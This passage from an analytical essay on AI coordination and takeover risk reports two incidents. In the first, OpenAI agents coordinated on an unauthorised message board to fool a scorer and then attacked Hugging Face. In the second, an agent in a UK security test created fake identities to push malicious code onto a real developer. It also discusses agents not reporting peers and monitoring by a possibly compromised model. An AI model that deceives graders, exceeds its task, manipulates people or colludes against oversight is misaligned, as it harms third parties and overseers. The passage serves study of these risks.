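About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, also made by OpenAI. By Critch and Krueger's count, they were many systems, because they ran separately and had only slow, improvised links to one another. For example, to share a file on the message board, an agent had to split it into many small pieces. Their goals made them closer to one system, because they shared the goal of fooling the same scorer, though each had its own task.

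The agents' similarity seems to have helped them coordinate. They often understood messages that look too cryptic for a newcomer. Separate agents also came up with the same ideas, so deleting their messages achieved little. On 6 July OpenAI erased an earlier message board before restarting its tests. Within about a day of the restart, a new group of agents had created another, and a few hours later an agent that didn't know about it created the board that most of them used.

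This supports the argument that near-copies would find it easy to work together. It is much weaker evidence about AIs from rival developers with different goals. Those AIs would have to bargain over who got what, and very little of the traffic on this board consisted of explicit trades.

### Was this a revolt?

The agents were misaligned in the sense that they did something OpenAI didn't want, and many of them recognized that the attack went beyond their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. But they were trying to pass a test, and the investigation found no plan to take power from humans. They put a lot of effort into deceiving the scorer and, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, very little into deceiving people.

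The agents in this incident therefore lacked the motive that the coordinated case requires. But the incident weakens the reassuring argument that AIs without long-range goals have no reason to conspire. These agents' tasks lasted several days, which was long enough to organize and carry out a serious crime.

The incident also bears on the hope that AIs would inform on one another. Wijk and colleagues searched all the records and found between three and six agents that considered alerting humans, but none did. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance of them all staying silent would have been about 6 in a million. But the agents were near-copies, so their choices weren't independent. Their silence also doesn't show that they were loyal to one another, since some thought that reporting wasn't their job and others saw no easy way to do it.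 Nobody had offered them a reward for informing, so the incident doesn't show how they would have responded to one.

A few agents objected. One called the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan obeyed. But such concerns rarely changed what agents did. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope but concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

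These conclusions depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Wijk and colleagues used to read the enormous records. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The researchers didn't catch the model lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

Some warning signs preceded the attack. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Many of the attacking agents, including the main organizers, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that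 might be the last.

### The British tests

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had been targeting real people. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

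Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent. It tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. According to a summary of its reasoning quoted in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the agent planned to post a supportive comment from a second account a few minutes after its own, so that it would look like independent feedback. One agent was pretending to be two people, which an outsider could have mistaken for two agents working together. The person in charge refused the code.

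There was a little real cooperation. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts and materials it had created, and later agents found and used them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that a Mythos 5 agent deliberately published its own account details for other agents to find. But AISI describes nothing like the hundreds of agents that divided up the work at OpenAI. The AISI incident mostly resembles the lone attacker in the uncoordinated case, although this attacker was trying to solve a puzzle and had no reason to harm humanity.

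It is unclear what the agent thought it was doing. At one point it judged that the website it was using was probably real, but it seems to have decided that the software's developers were part of the test. In some runs, AISI had also set up the task incorrectly, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't succeed within the rules. The setup error can't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed. Willison found the attacks entirely unsurprising given the open internet access and missing filters.

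### How common and how dangerous?

An incident can prove that a behaviour is possible, but it is hard to use one to estimate how likely the behaviour is. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, only about 2% would have joined the attack on Hugging Face, but that figure includes many agents that never found the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, over 90% joined, but these agents were already cooperating with others. Neither figure gives the chance that agents doing ordinary office work would behave this way.

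The British figures have a similar problem because the runs weren't independent. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about 21%, but some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. Both sets of tests also used weaker safeguards than public products have. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the company's usual guardrails would have recognized the attack as unsafe. On the other hand, the record leaves out incidents that nobody noticed or disclosed.

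It is just as hard to judge whether such behaviour could grow into a catastrophe. The OpenAI agents broke into a well-known technology company within four days of starting their message board, but they still depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off. A group of AIs that wanted to disempower humanity would have to keep running after people tried to stop it, and would probably have to defeat other AIs that were helping those people. None of these incidents tested whether AI agents could do that.

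No incident has involved a war between powers equipped with advanced AI, either. Petrol stations and trading firms compete under laws that a government can enforce, but two governments in a crisis have no authority above them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't serving a rival company or country. The most useful evidence would come from a real crisis in which AI systems advised both sides, with records of what each system recommended and whether its government followed the advice. Governments would probably keep those records secret for decades.
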